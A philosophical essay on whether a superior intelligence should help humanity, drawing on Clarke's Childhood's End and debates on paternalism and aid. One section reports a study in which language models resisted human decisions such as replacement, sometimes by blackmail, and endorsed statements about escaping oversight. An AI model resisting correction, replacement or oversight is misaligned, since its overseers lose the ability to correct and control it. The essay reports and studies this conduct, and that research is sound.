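# Should a superior intelligence help humanity advance? Paternalism, human values and human continuity

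## What is the dilemma?

Whether a superior intelligence should help humanity advance is a question in moral philosophy. The helper, which might be an alien civilisation, a god or an artificial intelligence, is far more capable than humans and sincerely wishes them well. If it does nothing, people go on suffering and dying from things it could have prevented. If it intervenes, its help may change people so deeply that they or their descendants no longer care about the things people care about now. Parts of the problem belong to older debates about paternalism (interfering with someone without their consent, for their own good), what makes someone the same person after a great change, and how to compare a world of humans with a world of something else.

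Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) covers most of this dilemma. The United States and the Soviet Union are weeks away from launching ships to the Moon when huge alien craft appear over the world's main cities. Their crews, the Overlords, take control of the planet and govern it through the United Nations. Fifty years later, according to Cox-Strong's *Utopian Wasteland*, ignorance, disease, poverty and fear have almost disappeared. Automatic factories make necessities almost free, and crime has nearly vanished because people already have anything they would want to steal.

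Science and art decline too. There are plenty of technologists, but few people do original science, because it seems futile to spend a lifetime on a secret that the Overlords probably uncovered ages ago. There are many performers, but no outstanding new book, painting or piece of music has appeared for a generation. Živković, in *Utopia in Childhood's End by Arthur C. Clarke*, attributes the decline to the constant presence of the Overlords, which smothers curiosity. Some artists set up an island colony, New Athens, to recover what has been lost. They experiment a great deal, and the Overlords neither help nor hinder them.

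Then one child begins to dream of other planets, and the change spreads to all the other children. Their minds merge into one, which leaves to join the Overmind, a vast bodiless intelligence that the Overlords turn out to have served all along. The adults have no more children. Many kill themselves, the colonists of New Athens blow up their island, and the departing children use up the Earth as fuel.

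The novel gives the Overlords a strong case for landing, though it is also easy to read as a warning against letting them. The critic Mark Hillegas, whom Cox-Strong quotes to disagree with, credits them with arriving just in time to stop humans from turning the planet into a radioactive wasteland. Samuelson (1973), in *Childhood's End*, agrees at least that humanity could not have defused its self-destructive tendencies without them. Even without a war, disease and hunger would have continued to harm people every year the Overlords stayed away. A defender of staying away can reply that failing to prevent a harm differs from causing it. That may be true, but it is a better defence for a stranger than for an agent that cares about the victims and could save them with little sacrifice.

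The problem with helping is that those who benefit may not be those the helper set out to help. When a doctor cures a patient, the same person who was ill recovers and can judge whether the treatment was worth having. In Clarke's story, this gradually stops being true. The people who saw the ships arrive wanted peace, and they got it. Those who grew up in the golden age had peace and little urge to discover anything. The last children had powers their parents could not imagine, but no interest in their parents. If the Overlords had come to help the first group, it is hard to say what they had done for that group by the end.

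### What the helper is like

The Overlords are poor helpers in that they lie. Samuelson describes how their story changes. They first say they came to prevent humanity's self-destruction, then that the Overmind sent them to oversee the children's metamorphosis, and later still they admit to studying it for purposes of their own. They do not cause the metamorphosis and are only "midwives" to it. Cox-Strong concludes that they were never benevolent, and that the golden age was a way to hold humanity until the end they had already scheduled for it.

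That may well be the right reading of the novel, but it makes the philosophical question too easy. A reader who rejects the Overlords because they deceive people learns only that deceivers make bad guardians, which few would have disputed. A fairer test assumes that the helper is sincere, so it wants humans to fare well for their own sake and has no master or hidden purpose. It also assumes that the helper is capable of achieving what it sets out to do, and better informed than any human about what its actions will bring about, including their effects on people's minds.

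Assuming the helper is sincere rules out malice, and the other two assumptions rule out incompetence. Ruling out incompetence is more interesting because that is what thoughtful people in the novel fear. They suspect that the Overlords do not understand mankind and are making "a terrible mistake from the best of motives". Under these assumptions, if art dies out, the helper foresaw the loss and judged that the benefits outweighed it. Anyone who still objects must explain what is wrong with that judgement, or why the helper should not be the one to make it.

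These are strong assumptions, and people facing an actual visitor could not verify any of them. Much ordinary resistance to powerful strangers comes from this inability to check. Setting the doubts aside shows which objections remain when the helper is as good as anyone could ask for, though it doesn't show that such a helper exists.

### Four options, and the word "uplift"

In science fiction, "uplift" means raising the capacities of a less capable species or society. SF Encyclopedia's *Uplift* traces a dark line of such stories back to H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), in which a scientist uses vivisection to turn animals into something like men, and credits David Brin's novels with popularising the modern term. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *uplift n* comes from Brin's *Sundiver* (1980). The first example of the verb, under *uplift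 v*, comes from the same novel, where a protester's placard reads "Mankind Was Uplifted Too".

In Brin's galaxy, nearly every intelligent species owes its intelligence to an older "patron" and must undergo a long period of servitude in return. A sincere helper would not demand this. Brin uses "uplift" broadly. A passage quoted under *uplifting n* speaks of "genetic and cultural uplifting", so the word can cover changes to a society as well as changes to bodies and brains. SF Encyclopedia also suggests that writers may have adopted the term partly to avoid the associations of eugenics, but a more appealing name does not settle whether uplift is good.

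A helper has roughly four options. One is to leave humanity alone. In Clarke's story, the ships would pass by and the two superpowers would carry on with their rockets and bombs. Another is aid, which improves people's circumstances without altering their minds. The first fifty years of Overlord rule are mostly aid, as the Overlords stop the wars and fill the shops but leave people's brains unchanged.

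Transformation goes further and alters the capacities, feelings or values of living people. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* (a 1959 story, later a novel), an experimental treatment raises an intellectually disabled man's intelligence far above the human norm. He becomes lonely, and then he loses the intelligence he gained. Finally, in substitution, humans die out and other beings, thought to be better or better off, take their place. In Eric Frank Russell's story "Mana" (1937), the last man on Earth harms nobody, but he uplifts the ants to intelligence so that something will carry on after humanity ends with him.

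### Why the borders blur

A cure for ageing blurs the boundary between aid and transformation. It seems to be aid, because it repairs cells without directly changing beliefs or loyalties, and many people would ask for it. But much of what people want from life depends on how long they expect to live, so the cure could also change what they want.

Psychologists have evidence for this. Socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people's goals move from learning and exploration towards emotional meaning as the time ahead of them shrinks. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed studies published since 1992 and found that the most common emotional goal was a preference for the positive over the negative. Others included emotional closeness to other people. Old age itself does not seem to be the cause. *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults’ Loneliness*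 cites studies in which younger adults with chronic illnesses, who also feel that their time is limited, show the same shift. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies in which a shorter horizon was not associated with better emotional well-being, or was associated with worse. Those findings bear on whether the shift makes people happier and do not contradict the shift itself.

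If people's goals shift as their remaining time shrinks, a much longer future should shift them back towards learning and exploration. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has studied a person with centuries to live. A staff working paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, said that if people stayed in their prime for centuries, their attitudes and activities "would likely change significantly" (quoted in Reason's *You Shouldn't Live So Long*). People might feel less urgency, because anything could wait until tomorrow, and less commitment. The Council's *Beyond Therapy* (2003) complained that anti-ageing medicine would treat the whole of a healthy human life "as a condition to be healed", and the Council also discussed the effects on having children and on attitudes to death. These predictions come from reflection rather than experiment, and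 they are in tension with the psychology, which suggests that long-lived people would explore more, not put things off. On either account, people with the cure would come to want different things.

The helper cannot avoid the dilemma by curing diseases and leaving ageing alone. *Thinking About Aging*, published in First Things, observes that almost everyone approves of curing the diseases of old age one at a time, but ageing is what makes people vulnerable to those diseases, so slowing it might be the more effective treatment. A doctor who keeps pursuing the approved goal of treating these diseases therefore ends up slowing ageing, which is contested, through a series of ordinary medical steps.

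Similarly, in the golden age of Clarke's novel, the Overlords altered nobody's mind directly, yet curiosity withered. We can class help as aid if it acts on circumstances or bodies, and as transformation if it acts on minds. This rule is workable, and it classes a cure for ageing as aid. But aid defined this way doesn't guarantee that the people helped will go on wanting what they wanted before.

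It is also unclear what counts as leaving people alone. If Živković is right that the mere presence of the Overlords discouraged inquiry, then a helper that only waited in orbit would already be influencing people. To leave them completely alone, it would have to stay hidden.

The last children in Clarke's novel fall between transformation and substitution. Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013), asks whether they resemble caterpillars turning into butterflies or one species giving birth to another. He finds no good biological parallel for either. The least bad, he thinks, is the mass emergence of cicadas, but cicadas lay eggs and start again. The question is hard partly because each child was a living person who underwent a change, which sounds like transformation, while the adults grew old or died with no human successors and something else inherited the planet, which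 sounds like substitution. Huntington, in *The Unity of Childhood's End* (1974), points out that the higher state has nothing structurally in common with the human one and wipes out what came before, yet the novel treats it as a continuation of the human spirit. He thinks this contradiction succeeds as art, but a helper deciding whether to begin the process would need to resolve it.

### Two senses of "human values"

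People who worry that help will destroy human values may mean either of two things by "human values". They may mean what people care about, such as their children, their freedom, their gods, or being good at something. Or they may mean what is good for human beings to have or to be, whether or not people care about it. The two overlap, since most people think that what they care about is good, but they can differ, as when someone admits to having wanted the wrong things.

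In the first sense, the death of art in the golden age is a loss to the people who watched the ships arrive and to the few who moved to New Athens, but not to most of their descendants, who are content with sport and broadcasts and miss nothing. In the second sense, whether it is a loss doesn't depend on how many people miss it. If making great art is good in itself, the golden age is poorer without it even when nobody complains. If it has no such value, the colonists were grieving for something they were merely used to.

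The dilemma takes two forms, depending on whether "human values" means what people care about or what is good. In the first case, it is largely a conflict among the things people care about. They want an end to disease, and they also want grandchildren they would recognise, but the helper may be unable to give them both. In the second, the helper has to ask whether present human concerns are worth keeping, and the answer might be no. Živković reads *Childhood's End* along these lines, setting the passing ideals of mankind's "childhood" against a wider scale of value. New Athens matters little on that scale, and the Overlord who inspects it reports an interesting experiment that cannot affect the future. C. S. Lewis made a related point in a comment reprinted on The Book Catapult's page for the novel, praising Clarke for understanding that some things may have a higher claim on humanity than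 its own survival.

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether any such higher claim exists. Realists think that some things are good independently of anyone's opinion, and anti-realists deny it. The dispute affects how much the helper's superior knowledge matters. A sufficiently intelligent observer could know what people care about better than they do, because that is a matter of psychology. But the helper can know more than people do about what is good only if there is something there to know, and if the kind of intelligence that masters physics can also discover it.

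## Does knowing better give a right to overrule people?

A helper that knew better than people what is good for them could improve many lives by overriding their choices. Philosophers have long debated whether such knowledge gives a right to interfere, but mostly in cases like seat belts, drugs and doctors' lies to patients, where a government or professional knows somewhat more than the person affected and is sometimes wrong. Several of the usual objections to paternalism depend on that difference in knowledge being small.

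*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for a paternalistic act. The act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the agent does it without that person's consent, and the agent does it only because it believes the act will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Offering a malaria cure to anyone who asks for it isn't paternalistic, because it interferes with nobody. Disarming two states on the brink of nuclear war is hardly paternalistic either, because the helper also wants to protect the people those states would kill. Secretly putting the cure in the water supply is a better candidate. The second condition requires only that consent be absent, not that anyone refuse, so it covers people who never find out what someone is doing to them.

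Soft and hard paternalists disagree about informed choices. In the standard example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does, the soft paternalist would let him cross, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

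Weak and strong paternalists disagree about which mistakes justify interference. A weak paternalist would make someone wear a seat belt if she prefers safety to convenience, because leaving it off defeats her own goal. Only a strong paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to safety, on the ground that the preference itself is irrational or mistaken.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks instead whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, or only by an outside standard. The motorcyclist might be mistaken by his own standard if he would be appalled at the risk when thinking clearly. A helper could then describe much more as serving people's own values, and how much more depends on who decides what the ideal self is like.

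Soft paternalism could justify interfering with any choice if the helper applied it carelessly, because by the helper's standards no human choice is informed. If it held people back until they knew everything relevant that it knew, it would never let them act. Soft paternalism stays soft only if acting knowledgeably means grasping the main facts, such as that the bridge is broken, and the helper could usually explain those in a few minutes.

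### What remains of Mill's argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allows society to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. A superior intelligence could do a lot within that limit, such as stopping massacres, without claiming to know better than people what is good for them. But whether outsiders may step in uninvited is also a question about intervention between nations.

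Mill has several reasons for refusing to go further. A person has more interest in his own well-being than anyone else has, and the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than others can. He gives most weight to the prediction that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". These reasons don't apply to the helper, which by assumption cares about people, understands them better than they understand themselves, and usually gets things right when it interferes. Dworkin's older article *Paternalism* (1972) points out that even in the human case, arguments from good and bad results can create a presumption against interfering with people but can't rule it out absolutely. It is doubtful that such arguments create even a presumption against interference by the helper.

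Mill also values choosing for its own sake, and this part of his case holds up better. He thinks judgement, like muscle, grows only with use, so people who let others plan their lives need no faculty beyond imitation. A helper that can alter brains might avoid this problem by strengthening people's judgement directly, but one that gives only aid cannot. In Clarke's golden age, science declined without anyone forbidding it, much as Mill would have feared.

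Mill then imagines automatons in human form that build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks exchanging living men and women for them would be a considerable loss, even if those people were the "starved specimens" of his own day. He cares about what people are like as well as what gets done. He says a person's own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode". Even if the helper managed someone's life perfectly, that person would not be living in his own way.

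That counts against a helper that picks people's careers, spouses and religions, but not against one that gets rid of malaria, since a child who dies at four never develops any individuality. Mill also allows for advice. He says the gifted may claim "freedom to point out the way", and he would even let others press their advice on someone who hasn't asked for it.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, formalize a similar idea for AI systems. They represent a person's freedom as the set of ways of living she could reach, given the resources available to her, her characteristics, her society and how she can use what she has. Help counts as assistance only if it lets her advance plans that matter to her. The model treats her characteristics as fixed, so it suits aid much better than transformation, which changes them.

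Still, Mill's argument from individuality only covers what a helper should weigh, and leaves the decision to the helper. Mill treats individuality as part of well-being, so a helper that cares about well-being will already have counted it. The helper could then overrule someone whenever the other benefits were large enough, or whenever overruling her now would leave her freer later. Mill himself uses the second kind of reasoning when he denies that people may sell themselves into slavery.

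Mill's principle of liberty does not protect children or people in "backward states of society", for whom he thinks despotism is legitimate if it aims at improvement and achieves it. Humanity would not fall under this exception just because a helper was more advanced. Mill thinks liberty applies as soon as people can improve through "free and equal discussion", and humans can follow reasons however clever the helper is. But the discussion might not be equal. A helper that could predict exactly how people would react to each argument might talk them into anything, and that kind of persuasion would be hard to tell from force.

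Mill applied the test badly. He worked for decades for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and the peoples he thought too immature for liberty had long traditions of argument about law, ethics and religion. His mistake was convenient for an empire. A sincere helper would have no motive to make it, but actual visitors would also be applying a test that decided whether they could rule.

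### Sovereignty without wisdom

Liberals can also object that paternalism violates a right of autonomy even when it does good. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes this objection from any claim about results. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, gives the right its best-known form. He notes that "autonomy" can mean the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, or the authority to govern oneself. He models the authority on the sovereignty of nations. Nobody seriously doubts that Peru is entitled to govern its own territory without first proving that it does so better than anyone else could. Similarly, a foolish adult may have little capacity for self-government and still have all of the authority, which makes the helper's superior knowledge irrelevant.

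Feinberg contrasts sovereignty with the home rule that a state may grant to a region and later withdraw. Suppose a tactful helper lets people run their own lives as long as they choose tolerably well, but would step in if they didn't. These people have home rule rather than sovereignty, though they might live for generations without noticing the difference, because the helper might never need to step in.

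Feinberg admits that he cannot prove his doctrine and hopes that it will resonate with attitudes readers already hold, particularly towards themselves. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, regards Feinberg's arguments as the best available against hard paternalism and concludes from their failure that no successful case against it exists. The helper raises the stakes of this disagreement, because someone who refuses its help might give up centuries of healthy life, far more than a motorcyclist risks by insisting on his rights. Yet if the right lapses whenever a better-informed party sees a large enough gain, people never had sovereignty in Feinberg's sense, even if the loss seems too great for any right to justify.

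The comparison with nations also breaks down in a place that matters here. A state may intervene in its neighbour to save people from extermination, Feinberg says, because the parts of a nation are themselves persons with rights. The parts of a person are desires and organs, which have none. Humanity is like a nation in this respect. His argument therefore protects each adult from the helper much more strongly than it protects "humanity". If a world government refused the cure on everybody's behalf, a dying woman who wanted it could reasonably ask who had given her refusal for her. (Changes that must reach everyone or no one are harder, since then either decision overrides somebody, and consent by groups has problems of its own.)

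### Is it an insult if it is true?

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of what it expresses. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), argues that coercion can't be what makes it wrong, because a more coercive measure is sometimes less objectionable than a gentler one. He borrows an example from Peter de Marneffe in which a government offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their orientation, hoping to make them happier. The offer takes away no one's choices but is still paternalistic. In Cornell's view, paternalism implies that the other person cannot judge well for herself, and this is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. A superior intelligence that only offered humans better values would face the same objection.

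Seana Shiffrin, in a 2000 article on contract law, argues that paternalism is offensive when one agent substitutes its judgement for another's, on matters that properly belong to the other, because it thinks its own judgement is superior. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), traces the offence to a negative judgement about someone's ability to manage her own good. He argues that acting on that judgement treats her as though she lacked the capacity, shared by free and equal citizens, to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

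The helper's low opinion of human judgement would be accurate. If the insult is a false suggestion of incompetence, an accurate opinion is not an insult, and a passenger has no grievance when the pilot declines her help with the landing. But suppose an accountant sees that a client is about to waste her savings and moves the money to a better fund without asking her. He is right about the fund and right that she is bad with money. Yet she can still complain, because it was her money. Shiffrin's account explains this complaint well, since it concerns who was entitled to decide. The idea of insult adds little here, though, because the accountant has violated a prior right to decide, much like Feinberg's sovereignty.

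Quong's version leans more on equality. Citizens differ in judgement, so their equality has to rest on something else. The usual answer, from John Rawls, is that everyone above a minimum level of capacity has the same status, so a genius is no more of a citizen than anyone else. This may not hold when one party is as far above the genius as the genius is above a toddler. A defender can say that people still have the capacity that gives them this status after a greater mind arrives. The helper might reply that humans have set the minimum just below their own level, and ask why it should stay there. Quong is also writing about people who share political institutions, and an alien visitor may not belong to them.

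It seems more promising to ask whether people can make a particular decision. Doctors already do this when they judge that a patient can decide where to live but cannot weigh up an operation. Ordinary adults can decide whether to marry, smoke or move abroad, however intelligent the helper is. But even after the clearest possible explanation, they may be unable to judge a rearrangement of their brains whose results they cannot imagine. It would be odd to treat that inability as permission to go ahead, since it would be a reason for the helper to take great care.

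### Experts and bosses

Joseph Raz gives the best argument for deferring to a helper. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he treats authority as a service to those who live under it. According to his normal justification thesis, A has authority over B if B would comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by following A's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For example, a patient who works out her own dose of a heart drug will probably get it wrong. The pharmacist's dose would better serve her own reasons for taking the drug, and she would be foolish to average his figure with hers. If the helper takes the pharmacist's place, the thesis seems to give it authority over almost every part of life.

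Raz prevents this with a second requirement, the independence condition. Authority extends only to matters on which it is more important to decide correctly than to decide for oneself. This includes drug doses and flood defences but not friendship or marriage, because an expertly arranged marriage lacks part of what many people want from marrying. When the adviser is the helper, its authority depends almost entirely on this condition, which gives least guidance where people most need it. If a society is deciding whether to end ageing, for example, getting the answer right matters enormously, and so does who gives it. The helper may well have a view about how much self-direction is worth, but if its view settled the matter, it would be deciding how much people may decide for themselves. Anyone who cares about self-direction will want to keep that decision above all.

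In a later article (2006), Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could not rely on it to improve their decisions. People couldn't check a real visitor's sincerity, so even a perfect helper might lack authority at first and gain it as they came to trust its record. It would gain authority sooner in medicine, where people can count cures, than in morals, where they have no similar measure of success.

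In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing what others should do does not give a person the right to make them do it. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the moral experts are. The helper's record might eventually end disagreement about whether it is an expert on facts, but much of the disagreement about whether it is an expert on values would probably remain.

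Estlund does give the helper some basis for claiming authority. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but Estlund concludes that she has authority over him anyway because it would be wrong of him to refuse. A helper directing an evacuation before an asteroid strike could make the same claim, though its authority wouldn't come from its intelligence. That authority would cover only what people owe to others in an emergency, and it would end when the emergency does.

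Sarah Conly would give the helper more latitude to overrule people. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she argues that psychologists have shown how badly people choose, even by their own standards, and that governments should sometimes simply forbid the bad choice. She would ban cigarettes, for example. Cornell's examples from the research that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in *Nudge* include people who eat far more stale popcorn than they want because it is in front of them, and others whose guesses about the date of Attila the Hun's invasion shift after they write down their own phone numbers. Conly thinks that respecting choices made like this means respecting a rationality that people don't have. She permits coercion when it serves a person's own long-term ends, it works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no gentler measure would be as efficient.

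Critics of Conly's position usually worry that governments will blunder, serve an industry, or move from protecting health to moralising. The helper would do none of these, so her case is stronger for it than for any state, and a former smoker who gained forty years would probably not feel wronged for long. But Conly defends overruling people only about how they pursue their own goals. A ban on cigarettes serves people who already want to live, and her argument does not permit anyone to change what people want.

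Thaler and Sunstein prefer nudges, which steer people without removing options, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Keeping options open protects people from a human planner, because many diners still choose cake. But a superintelligent helper could predict which arrangement would lead each person to which choice, so it could get whatever result it wanted while leaving every option open.

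### Parents and children

Parents routinely overrule their children, and hardly anyone thinks they need a toddler's permission to pull it out of the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mill as placing the burden of proof on the paternalist when the person is a sane adult, but on those who object when the person is a child. If the helper is like a parent to humanity, the burden falls on those who object to its interference.

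A superior intelligence might surpass us by more than parents surpass a child, but greater ability is only part of what justifies parental authority. Parents also act for the adult their child will become, who will one day judge what they did. A girl whose parents made her learn to read at six can say at thirty whether they were right. It makes sense to say they acted "for her own good" because she will take over the life they are preparing and judge their choices herself. Parental authority is also temporary, and parents who still chose their daughter's clothes when she was forty would misunderstand their role.

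A grown-up daughter can look back and approve of her parents' decisions, but it is unclear who could do this for a species. Today's adults can't, because they have already grown up. Their descendants could look back, but they would have learned their values under the helper, so their approval might show only that the upbringing had worked. The same problem would be greater for transformed people, and the last children in *Childhood's End* would not even be interested in whether their transformation was justified. Whether later consent can justify a change that helped to produce it is a difficult question in its own right.

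Human parents also shape the person who will judge them, so the difference between them and a superior intelligence helping humanity is partly one of degree. But their child meets other families, reads books they didn't choose, and lives among adults who turned out differently. Parents also know what an adult is because they have become adults themselves. Nobody has seen a grown-up humanity, and the helper can learn from its own history at most how some other kind of being matured.

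The analogy does support a more modest role, in which the helper prepares people to manage without it. Mill points out that society has all of childhood to make its members capable of rational conduct, and has only itself to blame if many of them remain "mere children". By this standard, a helper that leaves people permanently dependent has failed, even if they are content.

### A guardian of morals

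Besides protecting people from bad health and bad luck, a superintelligent helper might want to stop them from behaving badly. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold think that the makers of superintelligent AI will have to face this possibility. Humans do terrible things to each other and to animals, so a powerful machine that copied human conduct would be dangerous, and safety seems to require machines that are ethically better than their makers. Price and Vold see a "getting started" problem, which is how to specify the ideals when people are confused and divided about them. They also see a "destination" problem, which is that ethically better machines would probably discourage people from lapses they now take for granted, such as favouring their own tribe. People might end up living in "a well-curated moral zoo", perhaps without noticing the limits on their behaviour.

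Price and Vold grant that losing the freedom to behave badly is sometimes progress, citing the bans on slavery, child labour in factories and smoking in restaurants. Those bans all protect other people, so Mill could accept them. Their health-service example, an AI that allocates resources more fairly than senior doctors do, is also mainly about what patients are owed. The zoo becomes more worrying when the keeper aims to improve the animals. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry calls this moral paternalism, and his 1972 article begins with a blunt statement of it by General Hershey, who ran the American military draft and thought that a fellow "should be compelled to become better". Compulsion can make people behave better, but someone who gives to strangers because the helper has removed every alternative hasn't thereby become generous.

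In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) used language models to test a question close to whether a good guardian would accept being overruled. They used constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers to fit a written set of principles, and developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. One constitution described a broadly Aristotelian virtuous agent that was honest, just and temperate, but also autonomous and conscious of its own worth. Another described a subordinate agent, modelled on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", which takes its goals from humans and accepts its assigned function. A third gave generic rules for being helpful and harmless.

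The researchers began with a small model, Mistral-7B, and reproduced their main results on two larger ones. They asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories, on topics such as gaining power, escaping oversight and standing firm against human authorities. They also tested the models' behaviour. In 50 scenarios, a user pressed the model over several turns to give up something, such as control of a process or access to computing power. In another 240, the model read staff messages announcing a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it. A judge model then recorded whether the tested model acted against the decision, by methods ranging from asking for reconsideration to blackmail. Separate tests measured whether users could get help with harmful activities such as weapons, cybercrime and harassment.

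Virtuous models endorsed the largest number of statements that the researchers classed as risky, and subordinate models endorsed the fewest. Virtuous models also resisted human decisions more than subordinate models did in the behavioural tests. Subordinate models were the easiest to misuse, while virtuous models were about as safe from misuse as generic ones. When a generic model was trained further on the virtuous constitution, it endorsed more risky statements but did not become easier to misuse. Further training on the subordinate constitution reduced the number of risky statements it endorsed but made it easier to misuse.

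Del Pinal and colleagues measured the "risk" in their title by looking for dispositions that would be dangerous in an extremely powerful system, not for hostility to humans. For example, a model's risk score rises if it denies that it would benefit from restrictions on its development. The virtuous constitution prescribes autonomy and self-worth, so it isn't surprising that models trained on it valued them. The more informative result is that models trained only on ordinary safety questions, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet, showed the same pattern on questions about power and oversight, which their safety training had not covered.

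This evidence comes from models far weaker than the helper, but it suggests that a human veto is less of a safeguard than it first appears. A helper with this kind of virtuous character would want reasons before it gave way, and might refuse if the reasons were poor. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that such beings could let humans flourish, perhaps within domains suited to human abilities, but that the outcome "would not be entirely up to us". But a helper that always gave way would serve whoever could command it.

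Their Aristotelian theory of flourishing also applies to the people being helped. Under this theory, rational agents do badly under arbitrary outside control, and need projects of their own and a sense of their own worth. A helper that believed this about itself would have reason to believe it about humans too, and so to leave them a good deal of control over their lives. It could avoid that conclusion only by agreeing with Aristotle that some rational beings are by nature fit to be ruled, and deciding that humans are among them.

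## Should a stronger society leave a weaker one alone?

A helper could leave adults in charge of their own lives and still save them from drowning, and many people would think it had to. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because the child's death matters far more than muddy clothes. The case illustrates his principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He was writing in November 1971, when war, a cyclone and poverty had left nine million refugees from East Bengal short of food, shelter and medical care. He wanted people in rich countries to see that they had a similar duty to help the refugees.

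Singer rejects the usual excuses for not helping. Distance can make it harder to judge what people need, but by 1971 relief workers on the spot could direct aid almost anywhere, and the helper would have no difficulty. Other people's inaction is no excuse either, since nobody would leave the child in the water because other bystanders had walked on. A more serious objection is that the principle is too demanding. Singer accepts that, as the world is, it would require people to work full time to relieve great suffering, which for a human being means giving up most other projects. For the helper, getting rid of malaria might be about as small a sacrifice as muddy clothes are for the person who rescues the child.

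About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 170,000 a day, so a helper that spent a week deciding whether to act would let more than a million people die. Most of them would be old, and the helper could save them for long only by slowing ageing, which might change what people want. It is hardest to justify letting young children die. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, some 13,000 a day, and many of them needed only clean water, a vaccine or a course of drugs.

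### Letting people die

Many people think that letting someone die is less bad than killing them. James Rachels challenged this view in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) with a story about two men who will each inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head, and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems no better than Smith. Defenders of the common view can answer that both men are so wicked that any difference between their acts is hard to see. They can add that people would have very little room to live their own lives if every death they failed to prevent counted as a killing. This second reply does not apply to a helper that could end malaria in an afternoon, because helping would take so little of its time.

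The distinction between doing harm and allowing it supports restraint better when the help itself does damage. If curing people of malaria also changes what they care about, the helper has caused that change but didn't cause the malaria. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse could then want the helper to hold back even if helping would do slightly less harm than waiting. But the two harms would have to be fairly close, and the death of 13,000 young children a day is far worse than a decline in painting.

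Singer also offers a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing *anything* morally significant. He thinks this is enough to require aid to the refugees, because new clothes and cars are not morally significant. It may not be enough to require the helper to act. If ending disease would slowly cause people to lose their curiosity, something significant would be at stake and the weaker principle would no longer apply. The stronger one still would, but someone would have to compare the losses. Pulling a child out of a pond is a good model for providing malaria drugs but a poor one for redesigning the brain, because nobody worries that the rescue will gradually turn the child into a different sort of person.

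### Freedom given by outsiders

The classic case for restraint is Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), which argues that a free country should generally not help the people of another to overthrow their own rulers. Outsiders can seldom be confident that the people will be better off, and the only good test of whether they are ready for free institutions is whether enough of them will "brave labour and danger" to get them. If they won't, the freedom that others hand them will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", and some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away. Those who join the struggle also grow attached to what they have made sacrifices for.

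These are predictions about results, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* classes Mill's argument as consequentialist. West Germany and Japan are exceptions, because occupying armies set up democracies there after 1945 that have lasted. But Mill wrote "seldom", not "never", and both countries had held elections before the occupations, so they weaken his rule without refuting it.

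Freedom is also unlike most gifts because it lasts only if the people who have it maintain it. The same may be true of a scientific tradition, but a vaccine works on a child whether or not the parents fought for it. Mill's argument therefore gives the helper very little reason to withhold medicine, even though it is a reason not to give another society a constitution.

One of Mill's exceptions even supports medical help. He thought outsiders could help a people who love freedom and are able to use it, but are losing to a foreign army. The Hungarians were winning their revolt against Austria until Russia joined in, and Mill thought Britain would have been right to declare that if Russia helped the wrong side, Britain would help the right one. Such help restores a balance that someone else has upset. Disease resembles the Russian army more than it resembles a native tyrant. People already value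 their health, have fought infections for as long as there have been doctors, and often lose only because they are too weak.

Mill meant his rule only for "civilized" nations. As in *On Liberty*, he excluded those he called barbarians. He thought they had no rights as a nation except the right to treatment that would prepare them to become one.

### Walzer's presumption

The American philosopher Michael Walzer revived Mill's essay in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), although Beaumont complains in *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence* that Walzer used it very selectively. The essay already had a following. Walzer recalls in *Mill's “A few words on non-intervention”* (2007) that almost every American leader during the Vietnam War repeated the idea that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese, but that the war's opponents took it most seriously.

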